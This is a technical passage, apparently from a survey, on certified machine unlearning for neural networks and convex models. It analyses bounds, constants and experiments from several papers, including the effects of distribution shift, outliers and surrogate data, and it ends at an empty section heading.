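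A network's many minima can also be equally low but far apart. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameter vector but leaves every prediction the same. Allouah and colleagues' certificate for non-convex losses still requires a unique global minimum. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues point out in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) that this requirement excludes virtually all practical architectures.

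A weaker condition, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, permits a whole connected basin of minima. It requires that

$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2\ge\mu\,(F(w)-F^*),$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest value of the loss. A small gradient then guarantees a low loss, and there is evidence that large networks satisfy the condition near their starting values. But it does not determine which minimum a run will reach, so it helps to prove that an unlearned model is accurate without showing that it is close to the retrained one.

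Developers also tend to stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The cancellation between the forget and retain gradients then leaves a remainder:

$$\nabla F_r(w)=-\frac{r}{1-r}\nabla F_f(w)+\frac{1}{1-r}\nabla\hat F(w).$$

For a strongly convex loss, the developer can easily fix this by measuring the last term and adding it to the bound, but that term can be large. With $\mu=0.01$, as in the earlier example, a leftover gradient of only 0.01 adds about 1 to the distance, ten times the amount due to the deletion.

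The constants are harder to repair. The slope limit $L$ and the smoothness constant $\beta$ must hold for every record and every parameter setting the proof covers. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so no finite $\beta$ exists. For its experiments, *Rewind-to-Delete* replaced ReLU with a smooth substitute and estimated the constants by sampling. It took the largest gradient of any training batch as $L$ and estimated $\beta$ by comparing gradients at 100 slightly perturbed copies of the model. The maximum over a sample can be lower than the true maximum, and a batch average can hide a single record with a very steep loss. Either error makes the noise too small. The printed formula for $\beta$ is also inverted, perhaps because of a typo. If the experiments used it as printed, the true constant is at least 23 times larger than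 the reported one.

A large number of parameters makes the noise vector longer, as in the earlier example with a billion parameters, but it does not invalidate the bound on the distance.

Finally, both gradient descent on the retain set and the usual Newton step need retained records. A company may lack these because it discarded its training data or is adapting a model that someone else trained. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) proposes a certified method for such cases. Radić and colleagues' result, described above, limits what anyone can do with only the model and the forget set.

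### Bounds that are true and say nothing

A bound is *vacuous* if it is true but no stronger than what we would know without it. Suppose training always keeps the parameter vector within a distance $C$ of zero. Any two trained models are then at most $2C$ apart, whatever the loss function or training data. A developer could ignore the deletion request, add enough noise to hide a distance of $2C$, and have a valid certificate.

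That noise would be enormous. One of the networks discussed below has 11.2 million parameters and a limit of $C=21$. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, each parameter would need noise with a standard deviation of about 203. The noise vector would have a length of about 680,000, while the model's parameter vector has a length of at most 21.

Mu and Klabjan use this comparison to criticise two earlier certificates for non-convex losses, whose noise grows with $C$ at least as fast as in the do-nothing procedure. The two are a modified Newton step and Langevin unlearning, which adds noise at every training step. The developers of Langevin unlearning describe its non-convex bound as "not tight enough to be applied in practice", because it depends exponentially on several settings.

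### Damping the Newton step

For a loss whose Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, a Newton step misses the retrained model by at most

$$\frac M2\,\lVert H_r^{-1}\rVert\,\lVert w^*-w_r^*\rVert^2.$$

In a network, neither factor after $M/2$ has a useful limit. Some directions have almost no curvature, which makes the inverse Hessian huge, and the two minima can lie anywhere. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, limit both factors by changing the algorithm. They train the model inside a ball of radius $C$, projecting it back whenever a step leaves the ball. For unlearning, they add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction:

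$$w'=w^*-(H_r+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla F_r(w^*).$$

They choose λ larger than the strongest curvature in any direction, so the matrix in brackets has positive curvature in every direction. They estimate its inverse by sampling retained records, which avoids computing the full Hessian. Because of the cancellation at $w^*$, they can compute the gradient from the forget set alone.

This removes the convexity assumption. In its place, the theorem assumes bounded parameters, a smooth loss with a smoothly changing Hessian, and training runs that each find the lowest point in the ball. An extension covers training that stops early. The main theorem gives

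$$\lVert w'-w_r^*\rVert\le\frac{2C(MC+\lambda)}{\lambda+\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, that is, the curvature in the direction where it is lowest. For a non-convex loss, Zhang and colleagues take this to be negative. The denominator is then smaller than λ, so the right-hand side is always greater than $2C$, the bound we get by leaving the model alone. The Newton step improves on that only if $\lambda_{\min}$ is greater than $MC$, which requires positive curvature in every direction. The size of the forget set does not appear in the formula either, so deleting one record needs as much noise as deleting half the data.

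The actual distance may be much smaller than a vacuous bound, so the bound doesn't prove that a method works badly. Mu and Klabjan tested the damped Newton step on a network that classifies photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, deleting the photographs of a few of them. They measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Without added noise, the step changed the AUC on the forget set from 0.9956 to 0.9957. Retraining a similar network without those photographs gave 0.9460.

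The damping is probably why so little happened. This test used λ = 2,000, at which a gradient of length 1 moves the model by only about 0.0005. In the main comparison, the researchers then added noise with σ = 0.01, as earlier papers had. If the smallest curvature is zero or negative, the theorem certifies the result at that noise level only for an ε above 8.8 million.

The step was not always fast. For a network of 136,386 parameters trained on hospital records, it took 294 seconds, while the original training took 266 seconds.

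### Rewinding the training run

Mu and Klabjan's own method compares two runs that start from the same parameters, which avoids the question of which minimum retraining reaches. In the two-valley example, both runs would normally descend into the same valley, because the tilt hardly affects the early steps.

Training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent, and the developer saves the model $K$ steps before the end. After a deletion request, the developer returns to this checkpoint, takes $K$ steps on the retain set, and adds Gaussian noise. The developer must also add noise to the original model before releasing it. Without a saved checkpoint, the developer can reconstruct one by solving for the parameters each gradient step started from, provided the step size is below $1/\beta$.

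The proof follows the distance between the original run and an imagined run on the retain set. At each step, the deleted records push the runs slightly apart, by at most $2\eta Lm/(n-m)$, where η is the step size. The loss may also bend in a way that amplifies the distance they already have. After rewinding, both runs use the same loss, so only the amplification continues. The final distance is at most

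$$\frac{2mL}{\beta n}\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta\beta n}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta\beta)^K.$$

This argument holds without convexity, a unique minimum or a finished training run, but it requires known values of $L$ and β, a constant step size, and gradient descent on the full data set from a fixed start. The experiments use large batches, which only approximate gradient descent on the full data set.

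In the convex proof, each step brought the two runs closer by a constant factor, but here the bound allows each step to move them apart by a constant factor, so it grows exponentially with the length of training. On the hospital data, Mu and Klabjan report $L=0.5946$, $\beta=0.2065$ and $\eta=0.01$. They trained for 78 epochs (passes through the data), or roughly 3,600 steps, and deleted about 1% of the records. With these values, the distance bound is about 104 with no rewinding. Repeating 74% of the training lowers it to 85, repeating 99% lowers it to 7, and only full retraining brings it to zero.

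At σ = 0.01 and 74% rewinding, a distance of 85 corresponds to an ε of about 36 million. The researchers acknowledge that every certified method in their tests kept reasonable accuracy only at very high ε. In this range, they treat ε as a relative setting with no specific theoretical meaning.

The method did measurably affect the face classifier. Rewinding 74% of training and adding the same noise lowered the AUC on the forget set from 0.9993 to 0.8998, below the 0.9460 of a retrained model. Part of that fall reflects general damage to the classifier, because the AUC on test photographs also dropped, from 0.9844 to 0.9534. A 19% rewind took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training.

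### Making the algorithm satisfy the proof

Both methods above need to know something about the loss that nobody can verify for a large network. Koloskova and colleagues take the opposite approach and build the necessary limits into the unlearning procedure. *Clipping* a vector means shortening it to a chosen length if it is longer. Their procedure first clips the trained parameters to length $C_0$, then repeats the update

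$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\gamma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t)+\lambda w_t\right)+\xi_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a gradient on retained data, γ is the step size, λ is the strength of a pull towards zero, and $\xi_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise.

Imagine running this procedure twice on the same batches, once from the original model and once from a model trained without the forget set. After the first clipping, the two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart, even if the training runs ended in different valleys. At each step, two gradients of length at most $C_1$ can differ by no more than $2C_1$. If the distance was $s$ before the step, it is therefore at most

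$$(1-\gamma\lambda)s+2\gamma C_1$$

afterwards, leaving the noise aside. In the convex proof, assumptions about the shape of the loss limited how the distance could change. Clipping enforces a limit for any loss, including one with kinks, so the developer does not need to know $L$, β or the curvature.

Clipping alone leaves a difference that someone could detect, and the noise hides it a little at a time. Hiding a piece of length $a$ has a privacy cost proportional to $a^2/\sigma^2$. Hiding the same distance in $T$ equal pieces costs only $1/T$ as much, because each piece is $T$ times shorter and the cost depends on the square. Without the pull towards zero, Koloskova and colleagues prove that the variance

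$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\,(C_0+C_1\gamma T)^2$$

is sufficient. More steps reduce the noise until $T=C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. Beyond that point, the distance that the clipped gradients may add outweighs the benefit of spreading the noise. A positive λ shrinks the initial distance exponentially, but it also pulls the useful parameters towards zero.

A second version clips the whole model to length $C_2$ after each gradient step and then adds noise. Any two clipped models are at most $2C_2$ apart, so the noise makes their distributions overlap, and each repetition multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1. Both versions use only retained data, so once they reach the target ε and δ, the developer can continue with ordinary training, which is post-processing and needs no clipping or noise.

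The model's accuracy depends on this later training. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, accuracy fell to almost zero during unlearning, then exceeded the accuracy from retraining within about one epoch. They conclude that the model still held useful information from its first training.

The settings of that run make this explanation doubtful. The step size and the pull towards zero together halve the parameters at every step. After 30 steps, less than a billionth of the original vector remains directly in the model, while the accumulated noise has a norm of about 40. The advantage over retraining may come from something else, such as a better scale for the starting parameters.

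The stated guarantee was ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, but the noise levels listed in the appendix seem too low for it. One setting for handwritten digits uses a single noisy step with σ = 0.028, and the clipping limits allow the two models to be 0.04 apart. The exact formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 6.6 for this setting. Several of the settings for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, give a similar ε under the paper's own bound. The noise listed for the simplest competing method, which adds noise to the clipped model once, does match ε = 1, so the published comparison between the two favours the new method.

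### When there are as many parameters as records

Having many parameters is a problem even for models with a well-behaved loss. Most earlier theorems work best when records far outnumber parameters. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) let the number of parameters $p$ grow in proportion to the number of records $n$. They study regularised generalised linear models, which include logistic regression but not neural networks.

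In this setting, the worst-case constants of the earlier theorems can be unbounded, although they are moderate for nearly all data sets. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the standard guarantee with *(φ, ε)-probabilistically certified approximate data removal*. With probability at least $1-\varphi$ over the draw of the training data $D$, the following must hold for every forget set $D_f$ of at most $m$ records and every set $S$ of models:

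$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[\text{unlearning } D_f \text{ gives a model in } S\mid D]}{\Pr[\text{retraining plus noise gives a model in } S\mid D]}\le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

In (ε, δ)-unlearning, δ allows a small failure for every data set. The new parameter φ instead allows the inequality, which here has no δ, to fail for an unlucky data set. A person whose records are in such a data set has no guarantee, however often the developer reruns the unlearning procedure. The definition also assumes that the data were drawn at random, so it is a poor fit when an attacker has planted some of the records.

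The main result is that one Newton step is enough for unlearning when a model has few parameters. If the number of parameters grows with the data, one step is unreliable even for deleting a single record, but two steps are enough for deleting any fixed number of records.

The noise helps explain why. Without a δ, the researchers use a form of Laplace noise whose average length is $p\Delta/\varepsilon$, where p is the number of parameters and Δ is the distance the noise must hide. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the noise averages 10,000 times that distance. The error left by the Newton steps must therefore shrink quickly as the model grows, or the noise will spoil the model's predictions. A second step starts much closer to the answer than the first and leaves a far smaller error.

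Larger forget sets may need more steps, and the theory covers them only if $m$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$. For a million records the cube root is 100, and for a billion it is 1,000. The actual limits also depend on constants, but these figures show how much narrower the range is than the capacity proportional to $n$ that Allouah and colleagues proved for strongly convex losses.

### The scale that certificates have reached

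The table gives the largest network trained from scratch in each of the experiments above. The first two rows report the AUC on test photographs with σ = 0.01. Both are compared with the same retrained model, although the damped Newton method started from a network trained with different settings.

| Method | Largest network | Data and share deleted | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
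| Damped Newton step, as tested by Mu and Klabjan | 11.2 million parameters | 32,000 face photographs, about 2% | AUC 0.985 | AUC 0.984 |
| Rewinding 74% of training, Mu and Klabjan | 11.2 million parameters | 32,000 face photographs, about 2% | AUC 0.953 | AUC 0.984 |
| Gradient clipping and noise, Koloskova and colleagues | About 20,000 parameters | CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% accuracy in 23 epochs | 50% accuracy in 30 epochs |

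The larger network has good accuracy but no meaningful ε. The smaller one has a usable ε, though it is weaker than stated, and its 50% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10.

Koloskova and colleagues obtained better accuracy by freezing an image network already trained on public data and training a new three-layer head on top. Only the head was trained on the forget set, so certifying unlearning in the head certified it for the whole model. Their unlearning method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining the head. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training of the head never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100 within 50 epochs, even with a much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

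None of these experiments involved a language model. A model with a billion parameters would be about 90 times larger than the largest network in the table, and the noise needed for certification is harder to tolerate at that size. In the version that clips the whole model, a simplified formula gives a minimum σ of about $1.34\,C_2$ at ε = 1. At that σ, the noise vector is about 190 times as long as the clipped parameter vector for a model with 20,000 parameters, and about 42,000 times as long for one with a billion. Koloskova and colleagues call this dependence on dimension the main obstacle to larger models.

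Freezing most of the network avoids the problem only if the frozen part was trained without the forget set. This may be the case for customer records that a company used to adapt a public language model, but not for a book or private document in the model's original training text.

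## Covariate shift between forget and retain data

The bounds so far depend on how many records a developer deletes and hardly at all on which ones. But deleting the records of the only hundred patients with a rare disease may change a model far more than deleting those of a hundred typical patients. A forget set that differs from the retain set can make unlearning slower, less accurate or harder to bound tightly. This difference does not by itself invalidate a certificate, although a recent paper argues that earlier certificates assume random deletions.

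### Kinds of shift

A typical training record consists of an input $x$, such as an X-ray image, and an output $y$, such as a diagnosis. The probability of a record is the product $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$: how often the input occurs, times how likely the output is given that input. *Covariate shift* between the forget set and the retain set means that only the first factor differs:

$$p_f(x)\neq p_r(x),\qquad p_f(y\mid x)=p_r(y\mid x).$$

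If mostly older patients ask a hospital to erase their records, the forgotten X-rays will look different from the retained ones. But if two patients of different ages have the same X-ray, they are still equally likely to have pneumonia.

*Label shift* means that the outputs occur with different frequencies, while the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. This happens if patients with tuberculosis ask for deletion more often than others, but their X-rays look like those of the tuberculosis patients whose records remain. Under *concept shift*, the relation $p(y\mid x)$ differs, for example because one clinic used other diagnostic criteria. An arbitrary outlier follows no rule and may be a corrupted image or a record that an attacker planted.

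Deletion causes covariate shift if the decision to delete depends only on the input, and label shift if it depends only on the output. If the decision depends on both, as when patients ask for deletion because their diagnosis was wrong, $p(y\mid x)$ usually changes too. Covariate shift and label shift coincide when the input determines the output. For example, a photograph of a ship has the label "ship", so deleting ships changes which inputs occur but not how labels depend on them.

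The *KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over draws from $p$, and it is zero only if the two are identical. It splits along the same lines:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_f\Vert p_r)=\mathbb{E}_{p_f}\!\left[\log\frac{p_f(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_f(x)\Vert p_r(x)\big).$$

Under covariate shift, the first term is zero. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* uses this decomposition to compare the original training data with a substitute dataset.

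None of the theorems discussed here treats covariate shift in the strict sense as a separate case. They allow either any subset of the training data or arbitrary records, so they cover covariate shift, but their guarantees are no stronger when $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

Deletion requests are rarely a random sample of the training data. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, note that requests often cluster by user or cohort, for instance when one jurisdiction grants a right to erasure. Others concentrate on a topic or class, such as a sensitive category of data. Allouah and colleagues also cite data that drift over time and corrupted data that a developer wants to correct. Even one person's request removes a cluster, because that person's records tend to resemble one another.

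### When a shift moves the model

Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$ and the model is a straight line through the origin, $\hat y=wx$. All retained inputs are at 1, where $y=1$. The forget set is 1% of the data, with inputs at 3, where $y=9$. Least squares gives the slope

$$w^*=\frac{0.99\cdot 1\cdot 1+0.01\cdot 3\cdot 9}{0.99\cdot 1^2+0.01\cdot 3^2}=\frac{1.26}{1.08}\approx 1.17.$$

Without the forget set, the slope is 1. Deleting 1% of the data changes the slope by a seventh, although $y$ depends on $x$ in the same way in the forget and retain sets.

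If the true relation is instead $y=2x$ and the inputs are unchanged, the slope is $2.16/1.08=2$ with the forget set and 2 without it. The first model behaves differently because it is *misspecified*, meaning that no value of its parameter reproduces the true relation. Fitting a misspecified model trades off errors at different inputs, and the result depends on how often each input occurs. A correctly specified model can match the true relation at every input, so the mix of inputs doesn't affect it.

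This holds for the *population solution*, the fit that unlimited data would give. With finite data, random errors in $y$ still move the model a little. If the model is correctly specified and the deletions depend only on the inputs, the forgotten records' gradients at the true parameters point in random directions and largely cancel, so the sum of $m$ gradients grows like $\sqrt m$ instead of $m$. For 10,000 deletions, the typical displacement is about a hundred times smaller than worst-case scaling suggests. A certificate cannot rely on this cancellation, because it must also hold for a forget set that someone chose by looking at the errors. A developer who measures the forget gradient instead of assuming the worst-case slope $L$ does benefit from the cancellation.

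A more flexible model can remove misspecification, but deletion can still change its predictions away from the retained inputs. For example, $\hat y=ax+bx^2$ can represent $y=x^2$ exactly. With both groups of data, the fit is $a=0$, $b=1$. After the deletion, only inputs at 1 remain, and every pair with $a+b=1$ fits them perfectly, so the retained loss is flat in one direction. If training includes a small penalty on large weights, retraining settles close to $a=b=0.5$. The two models agree at $x=1$, but at $x=3$ the original predicts about 9 and the retrained one about 6.

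A shift can also act through the curvature of the loss. With a penalty of $\frac{0.01}{2}(a^2+b^2)$, the lowest curvature in any direction is 0.27 on all the data but only 0.01 on the retain set. The distance bound divides by the curvature of the retained loss. Given the forget gradient at the trained model, the correct value of 0.01 yields a bound of about 1.5, and the true distance is about 0.7. A developer who had measured the curvature before the deletion would have used 0.27 and obtained a bound of 0.06, less than a tenth of the true distance, so noise scaled to that bound would be far too small to hide the difference.

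*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* contains a lower limit on what remains. If the full loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ and the forget loss at most $\beta$, the retained loss has curvature of at least

$$\frac{\mu-r\beta}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the forget set's share. The limit is positive only if $r$ is below $\mu/\beta$, which is 1% for a condition number of 100. Theorems that get $\mu$ from a penalty on every record avoid the problem, because deletion cannot remove the penalty. They pay for this with a looser bound from the start.

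### How one outlier slows unlearning down

Allouah and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which the forget set may contain anything. Most certified methods are fast because they start from the trained model, which is already close to the retrained one, but a single record in the forget set can remove that advantage.

The proof uses a simple model, an average. If 999 retained records average 0 and the record to be forgotten is 1,000,000, all 1,000 records average 1,000. In general, with $n$ records in total, an outlier at distance $nD$ from the retained average moves the full average by $D$, so an adversary who chooses the outlier can move the average by any amount.

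An average is easy to correct directly, but most models need gradient descent. Suppose each step removes 1% of the remaining distance, and the developer wants to get within 0.001 of the answer. Retraining from a point 10 away takes 917 steps, while unlearning from 1,000 away takes 1,375. If the deleted record had had an ordinary value of 1, the trained model would have started within 0.001 of the answer and needed no steps.

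An attacker could exploit this. Allouah and colleagues describe work by Marchant and colleagues (2022), who showed that manipulated data can slow certified unlearning and force the developer to retrain. In such a *slow-down attack*, the attacker tries to make deletion require so much computation that the service suffers, much as a denial-of-service attack overloads a website. The attacker can do this without damaging the model's predictions.

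This can still happen under the theorems for Lipschitz losses, because their limit on how far any record can move the model grows with the constant $L$, which an outlier can make very large. The squared loss on the outlier, $\frac12(w-z)^2$, has a slope of about a million near the retained average. Taking $L=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\mu=1$ in the earlier distance bound gives a displacement of about 1,001, which is correct but not useful. Allouah and colleagues point out that $L$ may grow with the number of parameters even if the model stays in a bounded region.

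The outlier makes unlearning slower but no less accurate, at least for a method that optimises on the retain set until it is close to the minimum. A method that adds noise without optimising first would need enough noise to mask a distance of 1,000, which would reduce accuracy.

### Training with trimmed gradients

Allouah and colleagues' remedy changes the original training, before any deletion request arrives. At each step, the developer computes every record's gradient separately. For each parameter, the developer sorts the $n$ gradient values, discards the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest, so an extreme record has little influence on any step. After a deletion request, the developer runs gradient descent on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise, as before.

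Their analysis bounds the distance from the trimmed model to the retrained one, once training has run long enough, by

$$\lVert w_{\text{trim}}-w_r^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{90}{\mu^2}\cdot\frac{m}{n}\cdot G_r,$$

where $G_r$ is the average squared gradient length of the retained records at $w_r^*$. Nothing in the formula depends on the values of the forgotten records. If the 999 retained numbers have a variance of 1, then $G_r=1$ and the distance is at most 0.3, whether the outlier is a million or a trillion. In practice it would be much smaller still, since trimming one record at each end of an ordinary sample moves its average by only a few thousandths.

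$G_r$ is small when the model fits each retained record well, so the bound improves for models with enough capacity. The bound needs no Lipschitz limit, but it requires every record's loss to be strongly convex and smooth, which excludes neural networks. The developer also has to fix the trimming level in advance. Trimming discounts rare but legitimate records, so a group that makes up 1% of the patients may have little influence on the model even if none of them asks for deletion.

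The theorem limits the forget set to a third of the data or to the share $\frac{12\mu}{5(\beta-\mu)}$, whichever is lower. For a condition number of 100, the limit is 2.4%, which looks too high. The proof requires the error from trimming to stay small relative to the gradient, and with the stated constants, this inequality holds only up to about 0.04%. The method may well work for larger forget sets, but the proof as written does not establish that.

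Allouah and colleagues used linear regression with 100 features and 1,000 training records. They turned 1, 100 or 450 of the records into outliers by adding 1,000 to their labels, then deleted the outliers. Unlearning took up to ten times as many steps after ordinary training as after trimmed training. The pattern was the same on 16,512 records of Californian house prices. The runs with 45% outliers exceed even the printed limit, so their success is evidence about the method, not the theorem. The researchers changed only the labels, so the experiment tests concept shift with extreme values, not covariate shift. The privacy setting was also lenient, corresponding to an ε of about 31 at δ = 0.00001 by the standard conversion.

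### Biased deletion and Newton's method

Guo and Cao study a less extreme and more common situation, in which all the records are genuine but the deletions come disproportionately from certain groups. A Newton step's error grows with the square of the distance between the trained model and the retrained one, and a biased forget set tends to increase this distance.

In the experiments, photographs in selected classes were far more likely to be deleted than others. The KL divergence between the training data before and after deletion measures the resulting shift. For scale, removing about three-quarters of the photographs in two of CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a divergence of about 0.1. Removing up to 10,000 photographs at random gave less than 0.00002.

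The table shows how far the unlearned model's F1 score on test images fell below the retrained model's at a divergence of 0.104. The paper's form of F1 equals accuracy.

| Data and network | Damped Newton step | Trust-region method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small fully connected network | 4.18 points | 1.37 points |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 9.28 points | 3.15 points |
| SVHN house numbers, ResNet-18 | 11.20 points | 4.09 points |

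On CIFAR-10, the gap for the damped Newton step also widened steadily as the divergence increased.

The *trust-region method* replaces the single Newton step with several short ones. In each round, the developer takes the best step within a ball around the current model, where a quadratic approximation of the retained loss should be reliable. The ball's radius is at most the length of the gradient divided by the local smoothness constant. If the loss falls by less than a tenth of the predicted amount, the developer rejects the step and halves the radius. If it falls by at least nine-tenths of that amount, the developer doubles the radius. The experiments allowed ten rounds on CIFAR-10 and five on MNIST.

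For a certificate, this method needs a smoothness constant only inside the balls it visits. It also assumes that the damped loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ throughout the region explored. After $T$ rounds with an acceptance threshold of $\eta$, the distance to the minimum $\hat w$ of the damped loss $f$ is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\mu}\big(f(w^*)-f(\hat w)\big)}\;\left(1-\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\beta}\right)^{T/2}.$$

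Two further factors in the published formula can only make the bound larger. With $\eta=0.1$ and ten rounds, the bracketed term shrinks the bound by 41% if the condition number is 1, and by 0.5% if it is 100. The steps may bring the model much closer than the bound guarantees, but the noise in a certificate has to match the bound. The minimum of the damped loss is the retrained model only if retraining uses the same penalty, but the listed settings for CIFAR-10 have a weight penalty of 0.0005 for training and 20 for certification.

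The better accuracy in the table is encouraging but hard to interpret. The list of settings omits ε and δ, so the strength of the certificates is unknown. The retrained models for the two methods also scored differently on CIFAR-10 (78.43 and 76.79), and Guo and Cao acknowledge that this may explain part of the gap. They created larger shifts by deleting more photographs from the same classes, so the forget set grew along with the bias. They argue that size alone has no effect, but their supporting table lists divergences rather than accuracies.

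The extra rounds make the trust-region method slower. On CIFAR-10 it took 158 seconds, compared with 48 for the damped Newton step. Guo and Cao say it is still faster than retraining, but their timing tables don't include retraining.

### Whether certificates assume random deletions

According to Guo and Cao, earlier certificates based on Newton's method implicitly assume that the forget set is a random sample, and they fail when it is not. The first part of this claim is inconsistent with the definitions, which require the (ε, δ) inequality to hold for every permitted forget set. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), for example, requires it for all pairs of data sets before and after the change. Guo and Cao's own definition also places no condition on how the deletions are chosen.

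The accuracy results are also worst-case. In Allouah and colleagues' main setting, which they call "in-distribution", only the full training set has to be a random sample. An adversary then picks the forget set, as in Sekhari and colleagues' definition of deletion capacity. A request to delete every patient over 70 therefore counts as in-distribution.

Guo and Cao also argue that biased deletion increases the smoothness constants and therefore the noise. In the theorem for the damped Newton step, however, those constants apply to each record's loss separately, so they hold for any subset of the records and deletion cannot raise them. The theorem's bound is already vacuous for random deletions, and biased deletions do not make it worse because it does not depend on the forget set. The loss of accuracy in the experiment may come from a less accurate Newton step rather than from extra noise.

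| Result | Records the forget set may contain | Condition on the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ε, δ) certificate | Any training records for which the constants hold | None beyond the constants |
| Deletion capacity, Sekhari and colleagues | Any subset of a random sample | Whatever remains of that sample |
| Trimmed training, Allouah and colleagues | Any records, including planted ones | A random sample, for the accuracy result |
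| Trust-region steps, Guo and Cao | Any training records | Enough curvature after damping |

A certificate therefore holds under any kind of shift as long as its constants are correct. The constants are easiest to get wrong when the forget set is unusual. An estimate of $L$ from sampled batches can miss steep records, and those may be exactly the ones that someone later wants removed. The curvature example above fails in the same way, because the deletion makes a previously correct $\mu$ wrong.

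A certificate also doesn't protect accuracy, because the retrained model may be less accurate than the original. In the first example, the retrained line fits the retained data perfectly, but on the original mix of inputs its average squared error is 0.36, compared with 0.33 for the original line. Successful unlearning has to reproduce this loss of accuracy. Guo and Cao therefore compare the unlearned model's accuracy with the retrained model's rather than the original's.

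Deleting planted outliers does less harm than deleting a biased selection of genuine records. If the remaining records are a random sample once the outliers are removed, Allouah and colleagues' bound on the error contains only a sampling term of order $1/(n-m)$, where $m$ of the $n$ records are deleted. If an adversary chooses which genuine records to delete, the retained data are no longer representative, and the bound gains a term $(m/n)^2$. For 100,000 deletions out of a million, the first term is about 0.000001 and the second is 0.01, before constants.

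### Unlearning with surrogate data

*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* proposes that companies that no longer have their retain set replace the missing records with a surrogate data set, such as similar public data. The relevant mismatch is then between the original data and the surrogate, rather than between the forget and retain sets.

The method is a Newton step. Its gradient comes from the forget set alone, through the cancellation at $w^*$. For the Hessian, the developer takes the surrogate's Hessian $H_s$ in place of the one for the full data and subtracts the forget set's contribution:

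$$\hat H_r=\frac{H_s-r\,H_f}{1-r}.$$

The error in this estimate depends on the total variation distance between the original and surrogate distributions, written TV below. If every record's loss has curvature of at most $\beta$, the average curvatures under the two distributions differ by at most $2\beta\,\mathrm{TV}$. When both data sets have the same size, the distance to the retrained model is at most

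$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{Newton}}+\lVert\nabla F_f(w^*)\rVert\;\frac{2r\beta\,\mathrm{TV}}{(\mu-r\beta)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{Newton}}$ is the error that an ordinary Newton step leaves. The Gaussian noise is proportional to Δ, so it grows linearly with the mismatch. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss. Its proof also treats the average curvature in each finite data set as equal to the average in the underlying distribution, so Δ omits sampling error.

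The second term can be large even for a close surrogate. With the constants from the earlier worked example ($\mu=0.01$, $\beta=1$, a forget gradient of length 1 and one record in a thousand deleted), it equals about 25 times the total variation distance, so a total variation distance of 0.1 gives a bound of 2.5. A developer who only adds noise to the trained model has to hide a parameter distance of about 0.1, and needs no retained or surrogate data. By these bounds, the surrogate step helps only if the total variation distance is below about 0.004.

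In a synthetic experiment with 15,000 records and a linear model, the bound was 0.02 with the original data and rose from 0.23 to 0.41 across five increasingly mismatched surrogates. Test accuracy stayed between 72.3% and 72.4%, against 71.8% for retraining. We can infer little from this about how much certification reduces accuracy, because the default settings were ε = 5,000 and δ = 1. With δ = 1, the inequalities hold for any two procedures, so they guarantee nothing. At these settings, a bound of 0.41 requires noise of only about 0.00005 per parameter, compared with about 2 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

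The researchers also set the constants by hand, with $\mu=1.01$ and $\beta=1$. No loss can have both, since its lowest curvature would exceed its highest. If we use these values anyway, with a forget set of 10%, the surrogate step improves on leaving the model alone only if the total variation distance is below about 0.46. The upper bounds on this distance for the five synthetic surrogates are 0.38, 0.61, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.90.

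A company without its training data cannot measure the total variation distance directly. The researchers propose to estimate the KL divergence and convert it into an upper bound on that distance with the inequality $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$. They estimate the two terms described earlier separately. For the term that covers the relation between inputs and labels, they train a second classifier on the surrogate data and compare its predictions with the original classifier's. For the term that covers the inputs, they use the original classifier to generate artificial examples that should resemble its training data, then train another network to estimate how much these examples differ from the surrogate data.

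The estimates were close to the exact values on average but varied widely between runs. When the exact Δ was 0.23, the estimates averaged 0.21 with a spread of 0.12. An estimate that is too low leads to too little noise, so the stated ε does not hold. The researchers acknowledge that using an approximate distance gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem does.

The label part of this estimate is unnecessary for models whose Hessian depends on the inputs but not on the labels, such as linear regression with squared loss and logistic regression. The surrogate then needs no labels, and only the difference between the input distributions adds to the noise. Concept shift alone would therefore add no noise, but pure covariate shift would still add the full amount for the mismatch.

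## When forget and retain data overlap

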